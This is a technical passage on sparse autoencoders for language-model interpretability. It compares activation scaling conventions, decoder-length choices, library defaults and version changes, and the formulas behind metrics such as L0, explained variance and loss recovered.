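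Lieberum and colleagues also use one constant per dataset, but choose it so that the mean *squared* norm is 1. They wanted to reuse the same $\lambda$ and gradient window across layers and sites. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) keep this convention in *Gemma Scope 2* for SAEs on the Gemma 3 models. When they train one dictionary on several layers together, they normalise each layer separately. Otherwise, a layer with activations ten times longer than another's would contribute about 100 times as much squared error at equal relative accuracy, and training would mostly reduce that layer's error.

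Llama Scope is a suite of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies all activations by one constant for the dataset, $\sqrt{d}$ divided by the average norm, as Anthropic does. The paper describes this as normalising the input to a norm of $\sqrt{d}$, but only the average norm becomes $\sqrt{d}$, so token norms still vary. Gao and colleagues rescale every token to the same norm.

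| Source | Norm after scaling | One constant for | Sparsity setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $\sqrt{d}$ on average | the dataset | $\lambda$ |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 1 (root mean square) | the dataset | $\lambda$ |
| He and colleagues | $\sqrt{d}$ on average | the dataset | $k$ |
| Gao and colleagues | exactly 1 | each token | $k$ |

Keeping $\lambda$ fixed across model sizes under the Anthropic convention changes its value under the Gemma Scope convention, and vice versa. Anthropic's default of 5 corresponds to about 0.22 at Gemma Scope's norm of 1 if the model has 512 dimensions, and to about 0.10 if it has 2,304. Using 5 for both models therefore gives the larger one roughly half the penalty under the Gemma Scope convention. Which convention transfers better between models is an empirical question, and the documents that introduce them don't compare the two.

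A few extreme tokens can make the root-mean-square norm of activations much larger than the average norm. If 999 tokens have norm 100 and one has norm 3,000, the average norm is 103 and the root mean square is 138. Scaling by the average norm therefore leaves the ordinary tokens about a third larger than scaling by the root mean square. Without the extreme token, both norms are 100.

Such tokens exist in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies unusually large activation values that occur in a few coordinates at a few positions, often the first token of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance, but only 3% when the first position is excluded. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the figure is still 99.7% after the same exclusion, so dropping the first token does not solve the problem in every model. Gemma Scope and Llama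 Scope both exclude start-of-text and end-of-text markers from training. A paper that used either one's scaling convention but included those markers could arrive at a very different constant.

### Rescaling each token separately

Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation vector the mean of its own coordinates, then divide by the norm of the result. The normalized vector is both the SAE's input and its reconstruction target. The division alone would turn both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.6, 0.8). The SAE has no information about the original norm, so no latent can represent it, and anyone putting the reconstruction back into the language model has to restore the norm separately.

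One reason to discard the norm is that Gemma 2 and similar models normalise each token's vector before every attention block and MLP, so these components don't receive the raw norm either. But the norm still affects what the model computes, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream, and adding a vector of length 10 can turn a stream vector of norm 20 much further than one of norm 200.

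Rescaling each token to norm 1 also changes how much its error counts. Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the squared norm unexplained on a token of norm 10, and 2% on a token of norm 100. With each token rescaled, the average error is 11%. If the whole dataset is instead divided by one constant, the high-norm token has 100 times the weight of the low-norm one, and the error is about 2.2% of the total squared norm. No single factor converts one figure into the other. A TopK SAE trained on tokens rescaled to norm 1 will also tend to learn a different dictionary, because low-norm tokens count as much in its loss as high-norm ones.

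Whitening rescales each direction in the activation space by its own factor so that all directions have equal variance. The safe approach is to report results for raw and whitened activations separately, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does.

### The length of decoder vectors

A second choice of scale exists inside the SAE. Each latent contributes its value times its decoder vector to the reconstruction, and Lamsiyah and colleagues write the resulting freedom as

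$$\mathbf{d}_j z_j = (c\,\mathbf{d}_j)\Big(\frac{z_j}{c}\Big)$$

for any positive $c$. A latent with value 4 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) contributes (2.4, 3.2), and so does a latent with value 8 and decoder vector (0.3, 0.4). The value doubles, the vector halves, and the reconstruction is the same.

This freedom is the source of the loophole in the L1 penalty described in the first section. Gemma Scope keeps every decoder vector at length one, while Anthropic lets the lengths vary and weights the penalty by them:

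$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert_2$$

Lengthening a feature's dictionary vector and shrinking its activation by the same factor now leaves the sparsity penalty unchanged. Anthropic considered this the most important change to its training method since 2023, but had not tested every change separately.

TopK has the same problem. Doubling a latent's pre-activations and halving its decoder vector puts it among the $k$ largest more often, although each unit of its value then contributes less to the reconstruction. He et al. therefore rank latents by value times decoder vector length. Conventions can also differ within a single comparison. When Anthropic compared Gated and TopK SAEs, only the Gated SAE's decoder vectors could have any length. The two SAEs' L0 and reconstruction error remain comparable, but the raw values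 of their latents may not be.

Anthropic treats $z_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert_2$ as the latent's real activation. To make $z_j$ itself equal this product, one multiplies each latent's encoder weights and encoder bias by the length of its decoder vector, then divides the decoder vector by that length. The 2025 update gives these formulas for JumpReLU SAEs but doesn't mention the thresholds, which must be multiplied by the same factor to keep the same latents active.

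An activation value in a paper is hard to interpret without knowing both the scale of the model's activations and the length of the decoder vectors. The Arabic latent in the first section was especially reliable above a value of 5, but 5 could be a weak or a strong activation in another SAE. The same is true of steering strength, the number by which researchers multiply a decoder vector before adding it to the residual stream to change the model's output. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, steered Pythia-70M with a fixed strength of 5 and decoder vectors of length one, so every added vector had length 5. That would be about 3% of the norm of unscaled activations of norm 149, as in Gemma-2-2B, but 500% of the norm of activations scaled to norm 1. With a decoder vector of length 0.1, the same strength would give about 0.3% and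 50%. Reporting the length of the added vector as a share of the average activation norm would make steering strengths comparable across papers.

Jedryszek and Crook's main experiment also depends on decoder length. They added a penalty on the encoder and decoder weights in the hope that SAEs trained with different seeds would learn more similar latents:

$$\lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert_p^p + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert_p^p\big), \qquad p \in \{1, 2\}$$

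With $p = 2$, the second term is the sum of the squared lengths of the decoder vectors. If every vector has length one, this sum equals the number of latents, which is constant during training, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. They point out that the same $\lambda_w$ may therefore behave differently depending on whether a program fixes decoder lengths. Unit length makes this term constant only when $p = 2$. With $p = 1$, the penalty still favours unit-length decoder vectors with few large coordinates.

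### One coefficient across layers

If a researcher trains L1 SAEs on every layer of a model with the same $\lambda$ and doesn't scale the activations, L0 will differ greatly between layers. The squared error grows with the square of the activation norm, while the L1 term grows only in proportion to it. Many latents are therefore active in layers with large activation norms, where the error dominates the loss, and few are active in layers with small norms, where the penalty dominates.

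Anthropic's 2024 results indicate roughly how large the effect is. The SAEs below had 131,072 latents and were all trained at the same activation scale on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer.

| $\lambda$ | L0 | Equivalent change of scale at $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | activations 2.5 times longer |
| 5 | 33 | none |
| 10 | 9 | activations half as long |

The last column follows from the rule that $\lambda$ must grow in proportion to the activation norm. If two layers were identical except that one had activation norms five times as large, the same $\lambda$ could give L0 values as far apart as 9 and 82. If norms differed by orders of magnitude between layers, no single $\lambda$ would work for the whole model.

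Scaling each layer's activations removes this cause of differences in L0, but L0 can still differ. At $\lambda = 5$ and the same average norm per dimension, Anthropic's SAE on the MLP had an L0 of 70, about twice that of its SAE on the residual stream in the same layer. The activations at the two sites differ in structure as well as norm. L0 can also be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

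McDougall and colleagues avoid much of the trial and error with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target. L0 then depends mainly on the target, although how strongly the penalty pushes L0 towards the target still depends on the activation scale.

A trained SAE remains sensitive to scale because its thresholds and biases are fixed. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version. When they rescaled the tuned model's activations to match the base model's average norm, L0 fell and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction worsened very slightly. An L0 measured on a model or kind of text that the SAE wasn't trained on may therefore partly reflect a change in norm.

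### Converting between conventions

Converting numbers from paper A to the convention of paper B requires both SAEs to be expressed with decoder vectors of length one. The scale factor $a$ is then the root-mean-square norm of the activations that B's SAE received in training, divided by the same quantity for A's SAE, with both computed over the same tokens. If a paper gives only an average norm, the result is approximate, and it can be far off when there are tokens with extreme norms.

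| Quantity | If activations are $a$ times longer | If B averages the error and A sums it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | × $a^2$ | ÷ $d$ |
| L1 coefficient | × $a$ | ÷ $d$ |
| L0 coefficient | × $a^2$ | ÷ $d$ |
| Weight-penalty coefficient $\lambda_w$ | × $a^2$ | ÷ $d$ |
| Latent values, biases, thresholds, gradient window | × $a$ | unchanged |
| Steering strength | × $a$ | unchanged |
| $k$, L0, error relative to a baseline | unchanged | unchanged |

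These rules apply whenever activations are scaled by one constant per dataset. They fail when activations are whitened or rescaled token by token. In those cases, a fair comparison requires running both SAEs on the same activations and measuring their errors in the same space.

Anthropic's tanh penalty needs two conversions, because it contains a constant of its own:

$$\lambda \sum_j \tanh\big(c\, z_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert_2\big), \qquad c = 4$$

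The coefficient $\lambda$ is multiplied by $a^2$, as with L0, and $c$ is divided by $a$. Changing the scale without changing $c$ would change how the penalty behaves. At Anthropic's scale, a latent with value 4.8 incurs nearly the full penalty, so the sum is close to a count of active latents. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, the same latent has value 0.1 when activations are scaled to norm 1. With $c = 4$, it then incurs only tanh(0.4) ≈ 0.38 of the full penalty. In that range the penalty rises almost in proportion to the value, so it behaves much more like L1.

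Differences in units explain most of the gap between the reported widths of the JumpReLU gradient window. Lieberum and colleagues use a width of 0.001 and Anthropic uses 2, a ratio of 2,000. For a model with 2,304 dimensions, 0.001 at norm 1 becomes 0.048 at norm 48, which reduces the ratio to about 42. Anthropic's decoder vectors start with a length of about 0.58 rather than 1, which reduces it further to about 24 at the start of training. The remaining factor of 24 is a real difference between the two training methods.

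## What differs between code libraries and released dictionaries

Researchers seldom need to write an SAE training program from scratch, because they can use an open-source library or download a dictionary that someone else trained. The libraries include SAELens, maintained by Decode Research; Llamascopium (formerly Language-Model-SAEs), from the research group OpenMOSS; dictionary_learning; and sparsify, from EleutherAI. The libraries' defaults determine many of the choices described so far, often without the user noticing.

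### Settings in the libraries

SAELens and Llamascopium offer many of the same SAE designs, but with different defaults.

| | SAELens (version 6) | Llamascopium |
|---|---|---|
| Activation scaling | none, one constant for the dataset, or per token | one constant for the dataset (default), per batch, or per token |
| Decoder length | free, but counts in the L1 penalty | free, but counts in the penalty and in the choice of active latents |
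| Default $k$ | 100 | 50 |
| Default JumpReLU gradient window | 0.05 | 2 |
| Saved with the weights | training settings | training settings and average activation norm |

Both libraries can scale a dataset to an average norm of $\sqrt{d}$. Llamascopium users can also rescale each batch by its own average, according to OpenMOSS's reference page *Models*. The same token can then have different latent values in different batches.

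Copying an L1 coefficient between SAELens and Llamascopium is risky. Llamascopium sums the squared error over coordinates, scales activations to $\sqrt{d}$ and weights the L1 penalty by decoder length, as Anthropic does. Anthropic suggests a coefficient of 5, and Decode Research uses 5 in its SAELens example. But the default in OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders* is 0.00008, 62,500 times smaller. With a decoder vector of length one, that default would lower a latent's value by only 0.00004, so it would barely encourage sparsity. It may be left over from an earlier definition of the loss.

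OpenMOSS also gives two formulas for JumpReLU. With a threshold of 2, the standard formula in the training guide leaves a pre-activation of 5 unchanged, while the formula in *Models* reduces it to 3. Anyone who reimplemented the SAE from *Models* would get latent values that are too small.

dictionary_learning and SAELens both include Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU method, according to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. The post's author found that L0 barely fell during the first billion or so training tokens, which made the run look broken. A researcher who stopped early could therefore end up with a much higher L0 than the same settings would eventually give.

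The libraries also use different code to run the language model and collect its activations. sparsify uses Hugging Face's Transformers library. SAELens and Llamascopium normally use TransformerLens, which reimplements language models so that researchers can read and change their internal activations, but both can use Hugging Face's code instead.

### Defaults change between versions

Version 6 of SAELens raised the default JumpReLU bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and the starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 to make SAEs respond faster during training. Gemma Scope uses a bandwidth of 0.001 on activations of norm 1. For Gemma-2-2B activations of norm 48, the equivalent is 0.048, which is close to the new SAELens default and about 48 times the old one.

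The current SAELens documentation gives several values for the JumpReLU window. The default is 0.05, but Decode Research's examples use 0.01 with DeepMind's loss and 2 with Anthropic's. The description "JumpReLU, trained with SAELens" is therefore not enough to identify the window used in a paper.

Version 6 also removed the options to normalise the squared error, fix decoder vectors at length one, and choose how to initialise the decoder and its bias. Reproducing a run that used these options requires an older version of the library.

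Smaller releases can matter as well. On 10 October 2025, version 6.14.0 began rescaling the decoder of TopK SAEs during training, according to SAELens' *Releases* (2025). Later that day, version 6.14.2 changed the evaluation function's default behaviour to match the command-line tool's. Before that fix, a researcher who used both to evaluate the same SAE could have done so with different settings.

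### Naming the activation site

In TransformerLens, `blocks.12.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream before layer 12, and `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` is the stream after it. TransformerLens numbers layers from zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth. According to Decode Research, SAELens users who load GPT-2 from Hugging Face must write `transformer.h.1` instead of `blocks.1.hook_resid_post`.

Hugging Face can also return the whole residual stream as a list of hidden states. The first entry is the token's starting vector, so entry 12 is the stream before layer 12 and entry 13 is the stream after it. For many models, the last entry is the stream after the final normalisation, so it is not the raw output of the last layer.

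Descriptions such as "MLP output" can be ambiguous. Gemma 2 normalises vectors before and after each MLP, and Lieberum and colleagues trained their MLP SAEs on the output after the second normalisation. They trained their attention SAEs on the attention heads' outputs before the linear map that combines them.

Code can run without an error even when a user picks the wrong site, because SAELens accepts any activations with the right number of dimensions, and the residual stream has the same dimension at every layer. An SAE's identifier is also not always the name of its site, according to a comment in the loading instructions for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*.

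### Folding and centring the model's weights

TransformerLens can alter a model's weights in ways that leave its predictions unchanged but change its activations. One such change concerns normalisation layers, which rescale a vector and then multiply each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. If $\mathbf{n}$ is the rescaled vector, $\mathbf{g}$ holds the gains and $W$ is the next weight matrix, then

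$$W(\mathbf{g} \odot \mathbf{n}) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{g})\big)\,\mathbf{n}.$$

Folding moves the gains into the weight matrix, as on the right-hand side. The product and the residual stream stay the same, but the activation just before the matrix becomes $\mathbf{n}$ instead of $\mathbf{g} \odot \mathbf{n}$.

Folding matters for Gemma Scope's transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on inputs from a model with folded gains and published code for loading Gemma 2 the same way. In an unfolded copy, each coordinate of the input would be off by a factor of its gain.

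Centring, in contrast, changes the residual stream itself. LayerNorm, the normalisation used in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, so TransformerLens can remove the mean from everything the layers write to the stream without affecting the model's predictions. For example, centring changes the vector (3, 4, 5) to (−1, 0, 1) and reduces its length from 7.1 to 1.4. An SAE trained on uncentred vectors may encode the centred ones quite differently.

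Gemma and Llama models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, so centring would change their predictions. Lieberum and colleagues turn centring off for Gemma 2. Decode Research says turning it off is often best for any model.

### Tokens, context length and precision

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave the start marker out of training, but versions of SAELens before 6 can add a start marker to the text and keep its activation in the training data. A later update let users train on selected positions only and stored the selection in the SAE's settings, according to a changelog that Safety CLI republished. In its training guide, OpenMOSS mentions filtering out "unnecessary tokens" but doesn't define them.

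If a program keeps the start marker, the scaling constant depends on the context length. Suppose ordinary tokens have norm 100, the marker has norm 3,000, and every chunk of text contains one marker.

| Tokens per chunk | Average norm | Root-mean-square norm |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 123 | 283 |
| 1,024 | 103 | 137 |
| Any length, without the marker | 100 | 100 |

Two researchers with the same model, text and scaling rule could train on activations with different norms if they split the text into chunks of different lengths. With the root-mean-square rule, ordinary activations would have about half the norm for the researcher with the short chunks.

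Some tokens other than start markers have unusually large activations. For their SAEs on an instruction-tuned model, Lieberum and colleagues also left out the tokens that open the user's turn, because these had much larger activation norms than the rest and were the same in every document.

Context length affects reconstruction error even after special tokens are removed. In Gemma Scope's residual stream SAEs, the error was close to zero at the first few tokens, rose rapidly and then levelled off. Evaluating an SAE on short texts will therefore tend to give a lower error.

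The choice of text seems to matter more in evaluation than in training. OpenMOSS reports that using a different general web corpus for training often makes little difference. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on several kinds of text and found that inserting the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because their training data was mostly English.

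Numerical precision matters less after training than during it. Lieberum and colleagues found a negligible effect when they switched both Gemma 2 and its SAEs from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Decode Research finds that SAEs often do badly when trained in bfloat16 and isn't sure why. TransformerLens also introduces small numerical differences because it does a model's calculations in its own way. OpenMOSS recommends using Hugging Face's code directly when activations must match those in other work.

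### Released suites

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different L0. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B model. Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025). The release also includes dictionaries trained on several layers at once. Every SAE for a base model has a version finetuned for the instruction-tuned model, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

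Llama Scope trained its SAEs with TopK and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards, so L0 in use can differ from the $k$ used in training. It also lowered $k$ gradually during training, and the final $k$ therefore doesn't fully describe the training run.

Lieberum and colleagues document Gemma Scope in detail, including the sites, excluded tokens, scaling rule, optimiser, number of training tokens and evaluation set-up. However, outsiders can't obtain the training text, which came from the same distribution as the private data for the first Gemma models. A dictionary's name can also leave unclear which SAE a paper used. Neuronpedia gives the full path of one transcoder, which ends in `width_16k/average_l0_52` and so includes its L0. SAELens also offers a shortcut ending in `width_16k/canonical`, which omits the L0.

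Smaller releases sometimes record details that matter for loading. *olmo 3 7b think saes*, a list of SAEs for the open model OLMo 3 7B Think, gives the activation scaling for each dictionary. Some take raw activations, and others need SAELens to normalise every token first.

### A question about decoder lengths

Even a documented convention can be hard to find. In *Norms of decoder weights*, a public discussion about the Gemma Scope transcoders, sjgerstner reported that the decoder vectors in each layer's lowest-L0 transcoder all had lengths within 0.00000024 of one. sjgerstner had found no mention of normalisation after training in the paper and asked whether Google had done it. Someone from Google replied that the training program resets every vector to length one after each update. sjgerstner then found the relevant sentence in the paper.

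The largest deviation equals two rounding steps above one in 32-bit arithmetic, which supports this explanation. The reply's reason for the constraint, the loophole described in the first section, is less convincing because that loophole exists with an L1 penalty, whereas Gemma Scope penalises the number of active latents. Fixing the lengths is still useful in Gemma Scope because it gives latent values, thresholds and the gradient window a definite scale.

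### Loading a dictionary in a second library

Some saved SAEs need scaled activations as input, and others need raw ones. Llamascopium stores the average activation norm beside the weights and folds the scaling into them only if the user asks. Around version 3.12, SAELens began folding the scaling constant into the weights after training, according to a changelog that Safety CLI republished. Its mid-run checkpoints store the constant separately, so they still need scaled activations.

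Suppose that an SAE was trained on raw activations divided by a constant $C$. To make it accept raw activations, Lieberum and colleagues keep both weight matrices and change the biases and thresholds:

$$\mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} = C\,(\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}} = C\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta' = C\theta$$

Latent values then become $C$ times larger. Alternatively, one can divide the encoder weights by $C$ and multiply the decoder weights and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ by $C$. This gives the same reconstruction and keeps the latent values from training, but makes the decoder vectors $C$ times longer.

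The formulas above also include the subtraction of $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ in the encoder bias, so the new library must not subtract the decoder bias from the input again. In SAELens, the setting `apply_b_dec_to_input` controls this subtraction.

The four-latent SAE from the first section, which reconstructed (3, 4) with one active latent, shows what happens when folding goes wrong. If the raw activation is (30, 40), then $C = 10$ and folding multiplies the encoder biases by 10.

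| Input | Encoder biases | Active latents | Squared error ÷ squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | original | 1 | 4% |
| Raw | folded | 1 | 4% |
| Raw | original | 3 | 73% |
| Scaled | folded | 0 | 100% |

If the user runs an SAE on unscaled activations without folding the scale into its biases, the negative biases are too small to keep the wrong latents off. If the user scales the activations for an SAE whose biases are already folded, the biases are so large that no latents are active. In a TopK SAE, L0 is $k$ whenever at least $k$ pre-activations are positive, so the user has to check the reconstruction error to detect either mistake.

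The next step is to compare L0 and the normalised error with the published values. Lieberum and colleagues measured the published values on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each, leaving out special tokens. Neuronpedia's page for the transcoder with a published L0 of 52 uses prompts of only 128 tokens. If a start marker activated 5,000 latents, for example, including it would raise L0 from 52 to 57 on the longer texts and to 91 on the shorter ones, enough that a correctly loaded dictionary could look broken.

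An exact match with reported results is unlikely without the original evaluation text. Choosing a neighbouring layer by mistake is harder to detect than a scaling error, because the residual stream often changes little from one layer to the next. Running the SAE on the intended site and on the sites just before and after it can reveal the mistake, since reconstruction error should normally be lowest at the site where the SAE was trained.

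## Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

Most papers report one number for an SAE's sparsity and one or two for its reconstruction quality. These metrics have fairly standard names, but their formulas vary, and the choice of formula alone can change a score by 20 percentage points.

### L0

For $N$ tokens with latent vectors $\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_N$, the formula for L0 is:

$$\text{L0} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i \rVert_0$$

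L0 is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show how the active latents are spread across them. An SAE has an L0 of 50 if 50 latents are active on every token, or if 1 is active on half the tokens and 99 on the other half. L0 also depends on the inference threshold and on whether the average includes special tokens.

Some papers, including *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), measure sparsity as the percentage of latents that are active rather than as L0. Multiplying this percentage by the dictionary's width gives L0, so 0.1% means about 16 active latents in a dictionary of 16,384 and about 74 in one of 73,728.

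### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error of a much cruder guess. In the centred version, the guess is the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{centred}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always predicting the mean scores 0, and anything worse than predicting the mean scores a negative value. The uncentred version divides by $\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i \rVert_2^2$, the squared error from always predicting zero. The average squared norm equals the variance plus the squared norm of the mean, so the uncentred denominator is larger whenever the mean isn't zero.

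In a hypothetical example, an SAE's average squared error is 5, the variance of the activations is 20, and the squared norm of their mean is 80. The centred score is 1 − 5/20 = 75%, and the uncentred score is 1 − 5/(20 + 80) = 95%. An SAE that always output the mean would have a centred score of 0% and an uncentred score of 80%.

The Gemma Scope SAE discussed earlier leaves 16% of the squared norm unexplained, so its uncentred score is about 84%. Its centred score is lower unless the mean activation is zero, but the norm and the error aren't enough to calculate by how much.

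A second choice is whether to divide before or after combining tokens. The formula above sums the errors and the variances, then divides. The alternative is to divide for each token, then average the results. The two tokens below are also invented.

| | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Token B | 4 | 196 | 2% |
| Add first, then divide | 6 | 200 | 3% |
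| Divide first, then average | | | 26% |

The same reconstructions explain 97% of the variance by one method and 74% by the other. Summing over tokens before dividing gives most of the weight to tokens far from the mean. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance if the first position is included, so an SAE that reproduced only that direction would score 97%.

These two choices alone give four versions of explained variance. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) gives the formula it uses to test reconstructions, which is centred and sums before dividing. When a paper says only "explained variance", readers have to look for the formula in its code.

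### Loss recovered and the rise in cross-entropy

Squared error weights every direction equally, but some directions may affect the language model's predictions far more than others. Researchers therefore also replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and test how well it predicts text, as Gao and colleagues did with GPT-4. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

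The plain rise in cross-entropy is

$$\Delta\text{CE} = L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}},$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unaltered model and $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with reconstructions. Loss recovered puts this rise on a scale set by a destructive baseline with loss $L_{\text{abl}}$:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta\text{CE}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

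*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a shared test suite for SAEs, uses zero ablation as the baseline, which replaces every activation with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the average activation instead, and usually raises the loss less because it preserves what all activations have in common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original loss is 2.40 and the loss with reconstructions is 2.60.

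| Baseline | Loss with baseline | Loss recovered | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 12.40 | 98% | 0.20 |
| Mean ablation | 6.40 | 95% | 0.20 |

The SAE does the same damage in both rows, but a reader who saw 98% in one paper and 95% in another might conclude that the second SAE does more than twice as much damage.

The baseline can even reverse a ranking. Kim and colleagues trained one SAE for several language models and measured the rise in cross-entropy for each model. For each model, they also trained a separate "native" SAE with the same width and sparsity. The last column below is calculated from the first and third columns of figures.

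| Model | Rise, shared SAE | Rise, native SAE | Rise, zero ablation | Loss recovered, shared SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 | 0.189 | 0.082 | 8.682 | 97.8% |
| Llama | 0.268 | 0.090 | 4.823 | 94.4% |
| SmolLM2 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 6.579 | 95.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.349 | 0.061 | 6.794 | 94.9% |
| OLMo | 0.398 | 0.128 | 4.485 | 91.1% |

The shared SAE raises Qwen3's loss by 30% more than Llama's, yet Qwen3 has the higher loss recovered because replacing its activations with zeros raises its loss more. Kim and colleagues also report "utility retained", a score in which 100% means matching the native SAE rather than the unaltered model. Qwen3 scores 95.7%, although the shared SAE raises its loss nearly six times as much as the native SAE does.

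Reporting the rise in loss itself avoids these problems. The rise can be interpreted directly, since an increase of 0.20 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 18%. If a paper also gives the original loss and the loss of each baseline, readers can calculate any version of loss recovered, but they can't calculate those losses from a percentage alone.

The rise still depends on which activations are replaced. Inserting the reconstruction at every token usually causes a larger rise than inserting it only at the last token, because later attention layers then also use altered vectors from earlier tokens.

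Nor does a small rise mean that the model's predictions stayed the same. In a test of the adapters that connect models to their shared space, without an SAE, Kim and colleagues passed Llama's last-token activation through the adapters and back for 1,000 texts. The loss *fell* by 0.008 nats, but the model's top prediction changed in 3.1% of cases. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects such changes because it compares the original model's probabilities $p$ with the altered model's probabilities $q$ over all possible next tokens $t$:

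$$\text{KL} = \sum_t p(t) \ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

### Editing latents while keeping the error

Reconstruction error also affects experiments that change a latent to see what it does. The simplest method changes the latents from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{z}'$, decodes them and gives the model the result. But this discards the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so the model's output can change even when $\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z}$. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an alternative that adds the error back:

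$$\mathbf{x}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}} + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

In their notation, this is $h + D(z' - z)$. In the worked example from the first section, the activation was (3, 4), and latent 3 had direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 4.

| New value of latent 3 | Activation if the error is dropped | Activation if the error is kept |
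|---|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | (2.4, 3.2) | (3, 4) |
| 8 | (4.8, 6.4) | (5.4, 7.2) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

An experiment that drops the reconstruction error needs the unedited reconstruction as a control. Suppose that switching off a latent in such an experiment raises the loss by 0.25 nats. If inserting the unedited reconstruction already raises it by 0.20 nats, most of the increase may have nothing to do with that latent.

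Keeping the error also has a drawback, as the last row shows. The L1 penalty shrank latent 3, which left part of its feature in the error. Setting the latent to zero doesn't remove that part, so the experiment can underestimate how much the model relies on the feature. With or without the error, a large edit can also produce an activation that the model would never compute itself.

Keeping the reconstruction error in an experiment makes lossy reconstruction a less likely explanation for a poor result. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for steering a model's output language in which SAE directions did worse than directions computed straight from the activations, even though the SAE edits kept the error.

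### Why papers compare curves

An SAE with a higher L0 uses more latents per token on average, so it normally reconstructs better. If SAE A explains 80% of the variance at an L0 of 40 and SAE B explains 84% at an L0 of 80, B's advantage may come from a better design or just from having more active latents. Training A's design at an L0 of 80 would help distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers train several SAEs of each design and plot reconstruction quality against L0, which gives a sparsity–fidelity curve. A design is better on this measure if it reconstructs better at every L0 in the range. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Scores on many of the tests in their suite correlate strongly with sparsity, so an apparent improvement at a single L0 may be noise or may come from a slight difference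 in L0 between the SAEs being compared.

In their own results on Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents per SAE, the designs differed clearly in loss recovered below an L0 of 100. BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training) and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, all except p-annealing and ReLU did about equally well. A paper that tested only at an L0 of 50 could therefore report a large advantage that would not appear in a paper that tested at 300.

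Evenly spaced values of the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ don't always give evenly spaced points on the sparsity-reconstruction curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on artificial data and found that L0 stayed near the true number of active features over a wide range of $\lambda$. A researcher may need many more runs to fill in the rest of the curve.

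### When two SAEs have the same wrong L0

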